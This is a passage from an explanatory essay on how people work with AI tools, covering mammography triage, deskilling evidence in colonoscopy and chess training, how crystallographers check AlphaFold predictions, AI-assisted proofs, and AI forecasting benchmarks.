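However, MASAI didn't test dividing the work on its own, because the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of judging the images jointly with the AI. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither of them had been suspicious. This arrangement also did better than conventional reading. It preserves the radiologists'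 independent opinions, but still requires two of them to read every mammogram.

There is little direct evidence on dividing work between people and AI. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance. On average, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be negative. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did significantly better, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may have differed in other ways.

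Dividing work by risk score also gives the least protection against the AI's most serious mistakes. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, the mammogram gets one reader instead of two, and in the British experiment described earlier, readers often missed cancers that the AI had failed to mark. MASAI's interval cancer results suggest that such cases were too rare to outweigh the benefits. A hospital with different scanners or patients would need to check this, for example by giving a random sample of low-risk mammograms a second reader who can't see the score.

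## What happens to unaided skill

A doctor who works with AI may have to manage without it when the system fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice a person needs to do the work unaided.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to, then leave a human operator to watch the machine and step in when something goes wrong. But manual skill and the ability to recall knowledge quickly both fade without use. The operator also takes over when something unusual has already happened, so he needs more skill than routine work requires. And he first has to work out what state the process is in, which someone who had been running it by hand would already know.

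More reliable automation makes the loss of skill worse, because the operator steps in less often. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned the job by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift or practise on a simulator.

The argument doesn't predict how fast a skill fades, or whether someone who uses a machine for half their work will lose it at all.

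### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known medical evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI detection software in colonoscopies, with the software on for some dates and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

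The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't change, but these were too rare for the study to detect a modest decline.

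Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of ability, and a lapse seems more likely. The doctors still did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies unaided after the software arrived, so they hadn't stopped practising. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that the skills of doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to change much in three months. They use this to dismiss other causes of a drift in skill, but it counts equally against deskilling.

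### What else changed that winter

Patients in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first (a median of 59 years against 62), which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men (45% against 38%), which raises it. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 only changed the odds ratio from 0.70 to 0.69. However, the records gave no reason for the examination in 37% of cases, and adjustment cannot correct for unrecorded differences.

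On 1 January 2022, Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had less urgent symptoms and fewer adenomas. If the doctors' total workload rose, they may have hurried. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

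The detection rate with AI doesn't show whether the doctors or the patients changed. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. An earlier trial of the same software found a relative increase of about 20%, which would raise the second period's unaided rate of 22.4% to about 27%. The 25.3% is therefore roughly what one would expect if the patients had changed and the doctors hadn't. It would also fit if the doctors had become less attentive and the software made up for about half of the loss.

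The size of the decline varied widely. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the unaided procedures in the second period but accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest. Regression to the mean could explain why the largest falls happened where they did, because high rates are often partly luck and tend to drop back. It would explain the average fall only if that autumn's rates had been unusually high overall.

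A before-and-after study can't rule out the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, including the season. A comparison with centres that didn't introduce AI would have helped, because the suspension of screening affected them too. If their detection rates had stayed level that winter, the case for deskilling would be much stronger. Sánchez classes the result as a signal that needs confirmation, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves call for randomised crossover trials.

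If the effect is real, it may also have made the benefit look larger in trials where AI raised detection. Doctors in those trials often worked both with and without the software, so their unaided results may have been worse than usual.

### Results from Japan and Norway

Two later studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports results from 2021 to 2023 at a Japanese centre that installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Over the three years, endoscopists who started with high unaided detection rates maintained them, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change.

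Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
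|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval just excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but is still consistent with a fall of about five percentage points.

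Pedersen and colleagues think both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect may wear off. But the Japanese doctors also had AI in some rooms and not in others, and their unaided detection didn't fall. Pedersen and colleagues respond that those doctors may have improved anyway over three years, which could hide a loss. Their own study would also miss a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 mm. And because the software didn't help the experienced Norwegians, they had little reason to depend on it.

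Taken together, the three studies give weak evidence that experienced endoscopists lose skill. They certainly don't show a lasting loss.

### Never acquiring the skill

Trainees who learn with AI from the start may never build the skill that the Polish doctors supposedly lost, which is the other problem Bainbridge described. A test of this has to compare the unaided performance of people who learned with AI and people who learned without it.

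All seven inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study used the software, so the study isn't such a test. They did better with it, but the gain didn't clearly last. Their detection rate was 36.3% in the last phase, up from 31.9%, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. After the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03. The lack of a clear lasting gain doesn't show that AI held them back, since earlier research cited by Pedersen and colleagues found that trainees' detection rates level off after about 300 colonoscopies.

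Studies of trainees often measure only how well they perform with AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents caught 82.3% of the breasts that experts considered suspicious when they reread mammograms with AI, up from 72.0% without it. Nobody tested them afterwards on new mammograms without AI, so they may not have kept the gain.

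Better tests exist outside medicine. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave high school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that an ordinary chat interface raised the students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on a later exam without AI by 17%. Students had relied too heavily on the program. A version with safeguards for learning removed most of the harm.

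Professionals show a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and hadn't finished significantly faster. In separate trials with 1,222 participants, people who had used AI did worse once they lost it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. But participants chose what to ask for, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

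Existing expertise may help people learn from a machine. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a three-month experiment in which AI improved patent lawyers' drafts. In a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers who had used it did better than colleagues who had never had it. This may be because junior lawyers could see that a suggested wording was different but not why it was better.

### A button that shows the best move

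In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested how much the timing of help matters. They recruited 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year. About half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. For 12 weeks, the players faced a chess engine set to their own level.

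*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' project page, describes two versions of the program. In both, the program alerted players when a position contained an important opportunity but did not show them the move. After the player moved, the program either confirmed the choice or showed the better move and explained it. Players randomly assigned to the second version also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it.

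Players without the button improved by 64%, and players with it by 30%. The researchers' public summaries don't convert these percentages into chess ratings, so the comparison between the groups is more informative than the size of either gain. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the difference was still present weeks after training ended.

Poulidis gives more detail in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Players pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. At first it made them play better in training, but the other group eventually caught up without it. The loss of learning came from requests in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Help with trivial or hopeless positions did little harm. (This finding is less secure than the main one, since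 players decided for themselves when to press.)

Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many told the researchers that using it made success less satisfying. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, 24% fewer games would have cut the gain from 64% to about 49%. So less practice could explain a little under half of the difference, and the rest would come from learning less per game.

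Players understood that the button was bad for their chess but pressed it more and more often. When the researchers asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of this group picked a version with no tips. The button did less harm to the most motivated players, but it harmed stronger players as much as weaker ones. The finding about stronger players fits poorly with the result for senior lawyers, though the strongest members of a chess club aren't necessarily experts.

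Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members outside the experiment. People who volunteer for 12 weeks of training may improve faster anyway, but there is no sign that even having the button was worse than not taking part.

### Practice or substitution

The chess players without the button had to commit to a move before the program showed them a better one. Early chess computers, which slightly improved players' results, only replaced the human opponent, so people still had to find every move themselves. The mathematics students and many of the chess players with the button could get the answer first, which left them little reason to work it out.

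Making help less convenient may be enough to change this. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied how easily people could get AI help with logic puzzles. People with easier access asked more often. Their unaided score then rose by 1.32 points, compared with 1.66 when help was harder to get and 1.95 when there was none. This evidence is weak, since even the largest of these differences could well be due to chance. Bastani has suggested making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints, but the chess experiment didn't test either.

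Feedback afterwards seems to help most when it is about failures. Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 online chess players in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*. Players did better after having an AI analyse their failures and worse after having it analyse their successes, but they were far more likely to ask for an analysis after a success. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), another version of the study, checked games against human opponents. The estimated benefit of analysing losses was also positive in those games, but statistically clear in only one of two models. Players chose whether to study their losses, and those who did may have been more serious about improving.

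Regular unaided work shows people what they can do alone. Chess and Go players play unaided in tournaments, but doctors have no equivalent unless a hospital arranges one.

In a letter responding to the Polish study and sharing its title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off and audit doctors' results separately with and without it. They think some loss of skill is harmless, because people can turn their attention to something else when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, as they did with calculators. The loss becomes dangerous if nobody preserves the abilities needed when the tool is missing or wrong. In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend sessions without AI for trainees, who might otherwise learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps.

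Nobody has tested these proposals, and the Polish results give some reason to doubt them. Those doctors already worked without AI about half of the time, so if their detection really fell, unaided practice alone didn't protect them. On those days they lacked feedback, since a doctor who misses a polyp with the software off never finds out.

A hospital could run the software silently while the doctor inspects a section of the bowel, then show its marks before the doctor moves on. The doctor would have to search first, would learn at once what they had missed, and could still remove it. The hospital could also use the recordings to measure what share of the confirmed growths each doctor had found before seeing the marks. Tracking that share over several years would be a better measure of deskilling than comparing one season's patients with the next, because the share depends much less on how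 many growths the patients have.

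## Protein structure: from solving structures to checking predictions

Specialists in protein structure had little unaided skill to lose, because they already relied on computers and instruments. AlphaFold instead changed which of their tasks were still worth doing. It competed with the programs that predictors write to work out a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, the units that make up the protein chain. It also gave a new tool to experimenters, who measure the shape, for example by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein.

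### A blind test every two years

In the early 1990s, some predictors reported successes on proteins whose structures they may already have known. A contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has prevented this since 1994. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Experimenters give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures are still unpublished. Predictors submit models, which independent assessors compare with the measured structures. The assessors know the teams only by number.

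The main score is

$$\text{GDT-TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

The assessors lay the model over the measured structure as closely as they can. $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom then lies within $d$ ångströms of its measured position. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre. Neighbouring central carbons in the chain are about 3.8 Å apart.) If 60% of the central carbons are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å, the model scores 82, the average of the four percentages.

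A random model scores around 20, and one with the right overall shape scores around 50. Above 80, the details are increasingly correct, and above 95, a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

### Fear, relief and a failed forecast

AlphaFold won CASP13, the 2018 protein structure prediction contest, by an unusual margin, though it had the best model for only about a third of the targets. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, Mohammed AlQuraishi (2018) estimated that the field had advanced at nearly twice its recent rate. He had entered his own program in the contest, and it did badly.

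He thought many predictors had reacted as he had. They first feared that DeepMind had outsmarted them with some brilliant insight, then were relieved to learn that its ideas were close to their own, and then belittled the result a little by crediting it to the parent company's money. He found it ironic that predictors, who had "bet their careers on trying to obsolete crystallographers", now worried about becoming obsolete themselves.

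The relief was partly justified. AlQuraishi estimated that about half of the gain came from simple ideas that other groups could copy, and DeepMind explained its method well enough for many of them to do so. But he also called the result an indictment of academic science. About ten people at DeepMind had beaten dozens of groups, which kept their discoveries secret from one another until each contest was over.

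He expected predictions to get the overall shape right in about four years, and most of the details only in the late 2020s. In 2020 AlphaFold2, a redesigned program, reached a median score of 92.4. It produced the best model for 88 of 97 targets, as he reported in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020).

AlQuraishi checked whether the median score was misleading before he accepted that the problem was solved for single protein chains. The organisers had found that year's targets harder than those of the previous few rounds, so easy targets didn't explain the result. Only five of the 93 models scored below 70, so the median wasn't masking many very poor ones. Three of those five were of proteins that formed part of larger complexes, which AlphaFold2 wasn't designed to predict. The measured structures of the other two came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method often used on proteins that may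 not hold one fixed shape.

"The core field has been blown to pieces," he wrote. He had the impression that predictors, who had the most to lose, agreed most widely on the result's importance, while people in more distant fields were divided. This is almost the reverse of what happened with clinicians and formulas, likely because the predictors had better evidence. They could compare AlphaFold2 with their own programs on some 90 proteins whose structures nobody could have looked up, and doctors rarely get feedback like that.

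### The receptor that nobody could solve

AlQuraishi thought predictors would have to change direction at once, while most experimenters could carry on as before for several years. Some experimenters benefited before the 2020 contest ended.

X-rays passing through a protein crystal produce a pattern of spots. To see where the atoms are, crystallographers calculate a map of the protein's electrons by adding up waves, one for each spot:

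$$\rho(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{\mathbf{h}} |F_{\mathbf{h}}| \cos\left(2\pi\,\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \varphi_{\mathbf{h}}\right)$$

Here $\rho(\mathbf{x})$ is the electron density at point $\mathbf{x}$, and $V$ is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit. The brightness of spot $\mathbf{h}$ gives the height of its wave, $|F_{\mathbf{h}}|$. The detector doesn't record the phase $\varphi_{\mathbf{h}}$, which determines where the crests of the wave fall, and the map can't be calculated without the phases.

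One solution, called molecular replacement, is to borrow approximate phases from a similar structure. The crystallographer uses a computer to position that structure in the crystal, calculates the phases it would produce, combines them with the measured brightnesses and improves the model until it fits the measurements. The method fails if the borrowed structure isn't similar enough.

Lupas and colleagues had X-ray data for a receptor, a protein that sits in a cell membrane, but had failed to solve its structure for almost a decade. In August 2020 the CASP assessors were puzzling over the extraordinary models from "group 427". One assessor said the group had either come close to solving the folding problem or cheated somehow. Lupas and colleagues therefore offered their receptor as a target, since nobody could have copied a structure that had not been solved.

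Group 427 turned out to be AlphaFold2, and its models solved the structure readily. They scored around 80, while the next best scored around 55. The other models had the right overall shape but too many local errors to supply useful phases.

Similar reports followed. *Crystal structure of the monocupin ring-cleaving dioxygenase 5-nitrosalicylate 1,2-dioxygenase from Bradyrhizobium sp.* (2023) describes a bacterial enzyme whose structure the researchers solved with an AlphaFold2 model after models based on related proteins had failed. It also cites a test by McCoy and colleagues in which molecular replacement with AlphaFold2's contest models solved 31 of 34 structures.

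An experimenter who starts from a predicted structure could still mistake its errors for real features, because an electron density map calculated with phases from the prediction tends to resemble it. Crystallographers therefore set aside a small part of the measurements while they refine the model, then check how well the finished model predicts them. A wrong structure will usually predict them poorly, even if the program gave it a high confidence score.

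### Which parts of a prediction to trust

AlphaFold supplies two kinds of confidence score with each structure. The first, pLDDT, gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100. It estimates how well the model reproduces the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours. Users generally treat the backbone of the chain as reliable above 70. Above 90, they also expect most side chains, the chemical groups that stick out from the backbone, to be in the right place. Below 50, the prediction is usually not useful as a structure, but the low score is still informative because such stretches often have no fixed shape.

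The second score, the predicted aligned error, applies to a pair of amino acids, A and B. It estimates how far B's predicted position would be from its true position, in ångströms, if the predicted and true structures were lined up at A.

Many proteins consist of two or more compact parts, called domains, joined by a flexible link. Both domains can have a pLDDT of 95 while the predicted aligned error is 2 Å within each and 25 Å between them. A biologist can then trust the predicted shape of each domain, but not their predicted arrangement. The prediction is good enough for identifying which protein family the first domain belongs to, but useless for designing a drug to fit the gap between the domains.

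Radiologists had to decide for themselves how much weight to give an AI's probability, but crystallographers have built much of this decision into software. Both of their main program suites convert pLDDT into an estimate of the uncertainty in each atom's position, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), and users routinely trim low-confidence parts before molecular replacement.

*Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts AlphaFold's scores for the contact surface between two proteins into the probability that the predicted contact is good enough by a standard measure. A probability is easier to act on than a raw score. The method, isotonic calibration, takes predictions whose true structures are known and fits a curve from score to success rate that never falls as the score rises.

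### Confident predictions against experimental maps

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, tested how far users can rely on AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions. They compared predictions with the structures that experimenters had deposited in the public Protein Data Bank. For 102 proteins, they also had good electron density maps, which they had calculated without using the deposited structures.

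The deposited structures fitted those maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56. The researchers had used AlphaFold predictions to make the maps, so any bias should have favoured the predictions. So when a prediction and a deposited structure clearly disagreed, the prediction was usually wrong.

| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Share of amino acids off by more than 2 Å |
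|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| *Same protein in two different crystals* | *0.3 Å* | *5%* |

The last row shows how much two measured structures of the same protein differ when the molecules are packed differently. Some difference is therefore normal, but even the highest-confidence predictions differed from measured structures by about twice as much.

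The 10% figure is a slightly unfair measure of pLDDT, which estimates local accuracy. Terwilliger and colleagues measured errors after laying one whole chain over another, so a domain with the right shape counts as wrong if it sits at a slightly different angle. When they corrected for gradual shifts and distortions, the median difference per protein fell from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å, the same as for pairs of crystals after the same correction. Users should be able to detect many of these shifts from the predicted aligned error, but Terwilliger and colleagues looked only at pLDDT.

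Errors in side chains are local, so this excuse doesn't apply to them. Among amino acids with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains pointed in a clearly different direction from the deposited structure, and 7% were incompatible with the experimental data. For pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. Incompatible side chains were just as common among the amino acids that the original publications had singled out for discussion (53 of 733, or 7%).

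The confidence score is still very useful for sorting good parts from bad. In the human body's proteins, only 36% of amino acids have a pLDDT above 90, and 42% are below 70. If the error rates in the table applied, roughly four in ten of all the predicted positions would be off by more than 2 Å. Someone who used only those above 90 would cut this to one in ten. (Many of the low-scoring stretches have no fixed shape, so there is no correct position to miss.)

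An error rate of one in ten is tolerable for studying evolution, where related proteins differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, but not for drug design. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as hypotheses and confirming the details by experiment.

The choice of experiment also matters, because AlphaFold was trained mainly on crystal structures and a new crystal structure may share its bias towards rigid shapes. AlQuraishi described AlphaFold2 as predicting what a protein looks like in a crystal, which can differ from its natural state. *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold* (2025) adds that the program usually predicts one shape even when a protein has several, and recommends magnetic resonance methods as a check. The errors of these methods should be less correlated with AlphaFold's.

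The predictions have also exposed some of the experimenters' mistakes. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* (2022) describes three targets from the 2020 contest with NMR measurements. For two, AlphaFold2's model fitted the measurements at least as well as the experimenters' structure. For the third, a very flexible protein, the experimenters' structure fitted better. In one case, using an AlphaFold2 model to guide a fresh analysis of the data led to a better experimental structure.

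It would be wrong to score a prediction simply by whether it agrees with the experimenter's structure, because that structure is also an interpretation. Choosing between the two requires comparing both with the raw measurements.

### What specialists do now

Much of the routine work of crystallography can now run automatically. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* (2023) presents a tool that alternates between predicting a structure and rebuilding it to fit the X-ray data. Terwilliger and colleagues had applied this approach to 215 recently published structures, chosen as relatively hard cases. The automatic result met a strict quality threshold for nearly half of them, and these are the 102 proteins in their comparison. People had already solved all 215 structures, so the success rate would probably be lower for unsolved data.

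AlQuraishi expected prediction to start reducing demand for crystallography after three to five years. In 2024, 48 of the 101 targets in the CASP prediction contest still came from crystallography and 49 from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules. These targets are a poor guide to the whole field, though, because the organisers look for difficult proteins.

CASP's organisers now use AlphaFold to look for hard targets. The CASP (2026) call for targets advises experimenters that a protein probably isn't hard enough if AlphaFold3, the 2024 version, can produce a high-quality model of it. The organisers particularly wanted antibodies bound to their targets, proteins with few known relatives, very large complexes, and RNA. This shows how the contest has changed, but it is only indirect evidence of what experimenters choose to study in their own laboratories.

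Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the large majority of methods in the 2024 contest used some version of AlphaFold, the program that had beaten the predictors' own methods. For single proteins, accuracy had hardly improved since 2022, probably because most predictions were already as close to the measured structure as experimental error allows.

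The contest also provides evidence on whether experts still improve on the machine.

- In single proteins and complexes, the best groups did slightly better than AlphaFold3 alone. They did so partly by assembling better collections of related sequences for it to work from.
- The best single-protein results in 2024 came from an automatic server. For much of the contest's history, methods with human input had done better than servers.
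- In predicting how drug-like molecules attach to proteins, AlphaFold3 comfortably beat every participating group.
- In antibody complexes, one group did unusually well by combining AlphaFold with an older method based on physics. Its results were still poor for some targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues couldn't tell how much the older method had contributed.

The antibody result is what one would hope for from a weaker method whose mistakes differ from AlphaFold's. AlphaFold relies heavily on evolutionary evidence of which parts of two proteins touch, and an antibody has no long shared evolutionary history with the molecule it binds.

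Choosing among predictions is a growing share of the work. A group can generate thousands of models of the same complex, and one may be excellent, but the group has to recognise which. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that the groups with the best models were not much better than others at ranking them, and so lost much of their lead. Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy.

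General-purpose AI agents have the same weakness. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on structure prediction. The agents did reasonably well when they could use databases, but they were barely better than chance at choosing among their own attempts.

Results from the 2026 contest came out at the end of November. Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best candidate structure. The report comes from the winning side and gives rankings without accuracy scores, so it doesn't show whether antibody predictions have become good enough to rely on.

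*Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, 2026) explains that AlphaFold had largely done what its makers built it to do, and that researchers elsewhere were already taking the work further.

### Checking a proof and checking a structure

Some computer scientists described a similar change in their work in November 2026. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. It uses no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. They credited the main ideas to an AI model and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), and wrote in a post on 25 November that such use of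 AI had become standard.

A proof is unusually easy to check because it contains all the evidence for its conclusion. A reader who could never have found the proof can still check whether each step follows from the ones before, without knowing how reliable the AI is or how confident it was. If someone translates the proof into a formal language, a computer can check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the researchers meant, but this is usually much less work than finding the proof.

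Crystallographers have a similar advantage, because X-ray data come from the protein and don't depend on the program's prediction. But their checks are slower, and each crystal structure tests only one prediction under one set of conditions, whereas a correct proof about networks holds for every network. DeepMind has released predictions for some 200 million protein sequences, and laboratories will test only a tiny fraction of them.

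For the rest, users depend on AlphaFold's own confidence scores. They have good reason to trust these scores, because researchers have compared them with experiments many times. But the comparisons mostly involve proteins that experimenters could crystallise or image, and the scores may be less reliable for proteins that nobody has managed to measure. Periodic blind tests on unfamiliar proteins are the best protection against this problem, and an overseer lacks this protection where no independent test exists.

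Checking also teaches people different things in the two fields. Khanna, Putterman and Song had to understand the AI's argument before they could simplify it, and they can use its ideas in their next paper. A crystallographer can confirm that AlphaFold's structure is correct without learning why the chain folds that way. Some object that a real solution would require this understanding, which Lupas and colleagues dismiss as semantics. They are right for someone who needs the structure, but a biologist who has confirmed a hundred predictions is hardly better than before at working out the next structure without the program.

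## Forecasting: updating when every judgement is scored

A crystallographer can test a predicted structure as soon as the X-ray data arrive, but a forecaster has to wait until the outcome is known. The forecaster then gets a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Outside board games, forecasting is therefore where people should be most likely to learn how much weight to give a machine's advice.

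### What the Brier score rewards

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the Brier score in 1950. For $N$ forecasts with probabilities $f_n$ and outcomes $o_n$, it is the average

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(f_n - o_n)^2$$

In the earlier example, a 70% forecast scored 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. If such events really happen seven times in ten, the forecaster averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. More generally, when the true probability is $p$, a forecast of $f$ has an expected score of

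$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second is the forecaster's squared error. Someone who says 90% when the truth is 70% can expect a score of 0.25, the same as someone who says 50%. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe. Because the second term is a squared error, the earlier formula for the best weight on advice also works for probabilities.

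### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and conflict records, and have no market price. Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and forecasters see the current price before they answer.

AI is probably ahead of superforecasters on dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI systems had matched superforecasters in May, and that 17 submissions now ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. These questions suit AI because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar changes have happened before.

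In July, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. But a forecaster can do well on these questions by copying the market price. According to Good Judgment, the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the market price with all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

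So nearly every forecaster on the benchmark, human or machine, had access to a more accurate forecast and would have done at least as well by repeating it. Their own forecasts can still be useful. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the consensus in busy prediction markets but still added information to it, as one would expect if its errors were partly independent of the consensus's.

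Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has other objections to the claim of parity. The superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally work in teams and revise often. The company also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. The cut came, but their Brier score was less than 0.01 better than the market's. If it hadn't, they would have scored 1, the worst possible score.

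Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) is better evidence that people can improve on a market price. On the day before the election, superforecasters' probabilities for 16 races scored 0.086 and Polymarket's scored 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting continued; a Republican win there would have widened the gap. About three-quarters of the lead came from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters gave the winning Democrats higher probabilities than Polymarket did. Races on the same night tend to go the same way, so this result is closer to one good judgement about the national mood than to 16 separate successes.

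The platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, can't see the predictions of its ten professional forecasters. It combines the professionals' predictions into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave the actual outcome of a yes/no question 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%.

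| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer difference reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, is far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still do well. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, the bots were slightly behind on yes/no and multiple-choice questions and ahead on numerical ones, though the samples were small.

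AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions and may have passed them on questions about data series. It doesn't yet lead them the way KataGo leads human Go players. The best weight on an AI's forecast is therefore probably well below 1 for a superforecaster and close to 1 for most other people.

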